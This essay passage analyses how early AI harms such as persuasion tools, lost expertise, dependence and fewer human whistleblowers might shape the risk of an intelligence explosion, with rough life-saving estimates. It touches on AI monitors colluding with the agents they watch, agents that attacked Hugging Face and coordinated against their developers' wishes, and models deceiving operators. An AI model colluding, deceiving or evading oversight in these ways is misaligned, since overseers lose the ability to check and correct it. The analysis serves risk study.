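Kokotajlo developed the example about tribal politics in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). Some of the tools he described choose what people read, some talk to people directly, and a "coach" tells a human persuader what to say next. Applied to an intelligence explosion, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tools for persuasion improve faster than people's defences against them.
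2. Ideological movements use the tools to recruit, and also on their own members, who become harder to reason with.
3. Governments and AI companies stop responding to evidence that a system is dangerous.
4. They build or release a system that they would otherwise have delayed.

He expected the tools and the defences to improve gradually and public reasoning to get somewhat worse, but he did not expect AI to drive people insane. He gave only a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, which means giving AI the right goals. But he thought even small advantages could matter. If one message spreads 10% better than its rival in every round of sharing, it will have nearly seven times as many copies after 20 rounds.

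Part of this has come true, since chatbots can change political opinions. It is less clear that AI makes opposing camps more stubborn, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a flattering chatbot brought people who disagreed closer together.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that public confusion would change decisions about AI. A small number of people in companies and governments would probably make the most urgent decisions in an intelligence explosion, and they would have test results and expert advice. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that public confusion could still matter if polarised voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and the legislature then fails to pass laws against serious dangers. That could block a treaty that takes years to negotiate. It would have much less effect on a choice that a chief executive makes overnight, unless persuasive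 AI had also changed the chief executive's beliefs.

### Experts nobody replaced

AI can also reduce the number of people who would notice a dangerous system. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that replace junior staff with AI save money now by using up the expertise needed to keep complex systems governable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the damage can begin before AI can do the job, because companies and students who expect AI to take over a field have less reason to invest in learning it.

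But this chain is slow. A profession with 100,000 members who each work for 40 years would lose 2,500 to retirement every year. If it stopped hiring, it would still have 92,500 members after three years, but only 25,000 after 30. If an intelligence explosion happened in 2029, nearly all of today's experts would still be working. Lack of practice could weaken their skills sooner, but the evidence from the Polish endoscopists is too uncertain to estimate how much sooner.

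People may also need fewer human experts if AI can check AI, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, argues. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents, and its operators can safely show it more secrets than they would show a person because they can erase its memory afterwards. This works only if the monitor does not collude with the AI it is watching. The essay argues that today's models mostly meet this condition, because they fail by doing their assigned task badly or too eagerly rather than by secretly pursuing some other goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly fit that description, since they were trying to do well on a test, but they also acted together in ways their developers didn't want. If monitors ever colluded with the agents they were watching, adding more monitors would not help, and people would need their own expertise.

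### Too costly to switch off

Noticing that an AI system is dangerous doesn't help if people depend on it too much to shut it down. Shutting it down gets harder as companies, hospitals and ministries reorganise around AI and let the alternatives disappear. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which this could end, with people handing over more decisions as AI improves until they can keep deciding for themselves only by accepting worse results.

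Dependence also gives power to whoever owns the technology. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law to make platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for news. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the dispute ended in an agreement. A company whose AI ran the country's hospitals would have been in a much stronger position.

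But people can depend on AI without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules or take authority back. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. The system people depend on may also be different from the one that becomes dangerous. If next year's model turns out to deceive its operators, a hospital can keep using this year's.

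Going back to an older model is harder for the companies that build AI. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. A company that stopped using its best model for research would fall behind its competitors, so it has a reason to explain away a warning. This dependence already exists among the people who would be closest to an intelligence explosion.

### Nobody left to refuse

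Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments treat people better because governments need them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government funded by taxes has a reason to want productive citizens. States funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and a state funded by AI profits might listen even less. *It's 2030* gives the example of AI tax inspectors, who would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government sent them after its political opponents.

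A reckless AI project would benefit in the same way. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of exposing serious wrongdoing. If the project has 500 employees, the chance that at least one will speak up is 99%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 employees remain, the chance is 18%.

A government could stop depending on people only if AI replaced most of its army and civil service, and courts and legislatures allowed it. That would probably take many years. A company could shrink a research team much faster and without asking anyone, so this danger is likely to appear in laboratories first. The danger would remain even if people learned to make AI perfectly obedient, because a small group could then use the AI against everyone else.

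### Catastrophe without an explosion

Some writers argue that early harms could cause an existential catastrophe even without an intelligence explosion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the familiar story of a sudden takeover *decisive* risk. She contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

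In her main example, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

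Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how much accumulated damage would be too much, so it is hard to tell whether the world is near that threshold.

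Kulveit and colleagues give a better reason to expect permanence. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they cannot run without people. For example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers and baristas work for money, and because the customer earns money by doing work that somebody else needs. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, most of that money will stop going to workers unless governments redistribute it, and people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Even the worst regimes of the past relied on human labour and eventually failed if they neglected basic human needs, but a regime that relied on AI might neglect those needs and still last.

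Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked throughout this process, and the economy could keep growing. *Who's in Charge?* adds an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete those working without it. If the people using AI let its judgement replace their own, important work could drift away from what humans value while humans still held the jobs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that corrects them. He thinks people will resist, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as screenwriters did more recently when they went on strike for rules on AI. But he concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, so while history gives good reason to expect resistance, it gives much less reason to expect it to succeed.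 Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help states predict and shut down unrest.

Another reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that this kind of disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It adds that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so it might be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to AI that had the right goals. It also suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge. That point is strong for the early stages, when most people still have wages and votes that matter, but it gets weaker as they lose them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic. It considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even if humanity survives every faster threat, and finds no good solution among the known proposals.

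Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in almost every role. Today's job losses could be an early stage of it, but most of the process would depend on AI that does not exist yet.

### What the further effect is worth

If an intelligence explosion is three years away, the hypothetical programme against present harms saves 300,000 lives. Suppose it also lowers the chance that the explosion kills all 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000. That saves another 80,000 lives on average, for a total of 380,000. A rival programme that works only on controlling AI would then have to lower the risk by about 1 in 21,000 to save as many lives, up from about 1 in 27,000 if the first programme had no effect on the explosion.

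For someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the further effect is worth 100 billion lives, far more than the original 300,000. But the rival programme is then better if it lowers the risk by just over 1 in 100,000. So the effect of early harms on the explosion is not enough reason for people who share Bostrom's view to put those harms first. Work on early harms would also have to lower the risk by more than the same money spent directly on control.

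The 1 in 100,000 is invented too. To estimate it for a programme that protects public debate, a funder would need at least three numbers:

- the chance that some crucial decision about AI will be close enough for better public debate to matter, say 10%;
- the chance that the programme changes the decision if it is that close, say 1 in 200;
- the amount by which the better decision lowers the risk of extinction, say 2 percentage points.

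Multiplying these guesses gives 1 in 100,000. If each guess is three times too high, the further effect shrinks to about 3,000 lives, or 1% of the direct benefit. If each is three times too low, it grows to about 2.2 million lives, or seven times the direct benefit. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much.

The further effect also depends on timing. Suppose the programme improves public debate steadily over the three years, but the crucial decision comes after 18 months. Only half the improvement arrives in time, so the further effect falls to about 40,000 lives, while the programme still prevents 300,000 deaths directly.

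Research could replace some of these guesses. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular content it creates. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises their priorities, which include finding the tipping points beyond which people lose critical influence and measuring which remedies work. A good experiment could also show whether a programme helps officials notice false claims. But no experiment can measure how much a better law would lower the risk of extinction, so any estimate of that effect will remain a judgement.

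### Could the effect be small, or even helpful?

If the explosion is only a few years away, most early harms have little time to build up. *My AI Opinions* estimates how long it will take to get from AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that *does* half of them, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. If an explosion begins soon after such AI appears, most offices will probably not depend on it yet, and the shortage of trained experts will hardly have begun.

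A successful campaign to slow AI down would weaken this objection. Kokotajlo now recommends a plan for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. A ten-year delay would give safety researchers more time to work, but dependence on AI and loss of expertise could also build up during those years. People who want a long delay therefore have a special reason to care about early harms.

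Visible harms can also make people act. *It's 2030* expects voters to force the American government to respond if AI causes widespread economic pain, because fear or dislike of AI is one of the few things supporters of both parties share. Jedlička thinks people may react even sooner. He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting the Singularity, whether or not it arrives.

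But the response could make things worse. In one scenario in *It's 2030*, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use AI in an attack. The government panics and stops the general release of new models. AI companies and security agencies keep using them in secret, China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Early harms are more likely to lead to good laws if somebody has drafted sensible ones beforehand.

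AI may also improve people's reasoning. Conversations with GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and AI can help journalists or legislators search thousands of documents for wrongdoing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately said little about such benefits, so their causal chains cannot show whether AI raises existential risk overall. Kokotajlo thought it possible but improbable that true claims would prevail if every side had powerful persuasion tools, since the internet had not made public debate more truthful. The comparison is imperfect because AI can also make claims easier to check, not just easier to publish as the internet did.

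A funder doesn't need to know whether AI makes public reasoning better or worse overall, because a programme that prevents some of the worst deception would help either way.

### Which early harms reach further?

The early harms most likely to affect an intelligence explosion are those that change what a few important people know or can stop.

| Early harm | How it could affect an explosion | Time it needs |
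|---|---|---|
| AI companies rely on their own models for research | A pause costs them their lead, so they ignore warnings | Already happening |
| AI deceives voters and officials about AI itself | Laws and treaties fail or come too late | Months to years |
| AI replaces employees who could refuse or speak out | A reckless project continues in secret | A few years in a company, longer in a state |
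| Companies stop training junior engineers and auditors | Too few people can check what AI does | A decade or more |

Most of the other harms matter mainly to the people who suffer them. For example, a student never learns algebra, a call-centre worker has to take a worse job, or a company uses an artist's work without paying. One can imagine a chain of events leading from any of these harms to extinction, but a chain of six steps, each with an even chance of happening given the steps before it, has less than a 2% chance of being completed.

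Mass unemployment is harder to classify. It could lead to a sensible law or a panic, and it could leave workers with less power to object to either. Nobody can say with much confidence whether preventing it would make an intelligence explosion safer, though there are many other reasons to prevent it.

Suicides among chatbot users also matter mainly in themselves. Preventing them is worth the money without any link to superintelligence, and inventing a link could do damage. A programme that had to be justified by its effect on an intelligence explosion would spend its money on officials and engineers, and very little on teenagers in distress.
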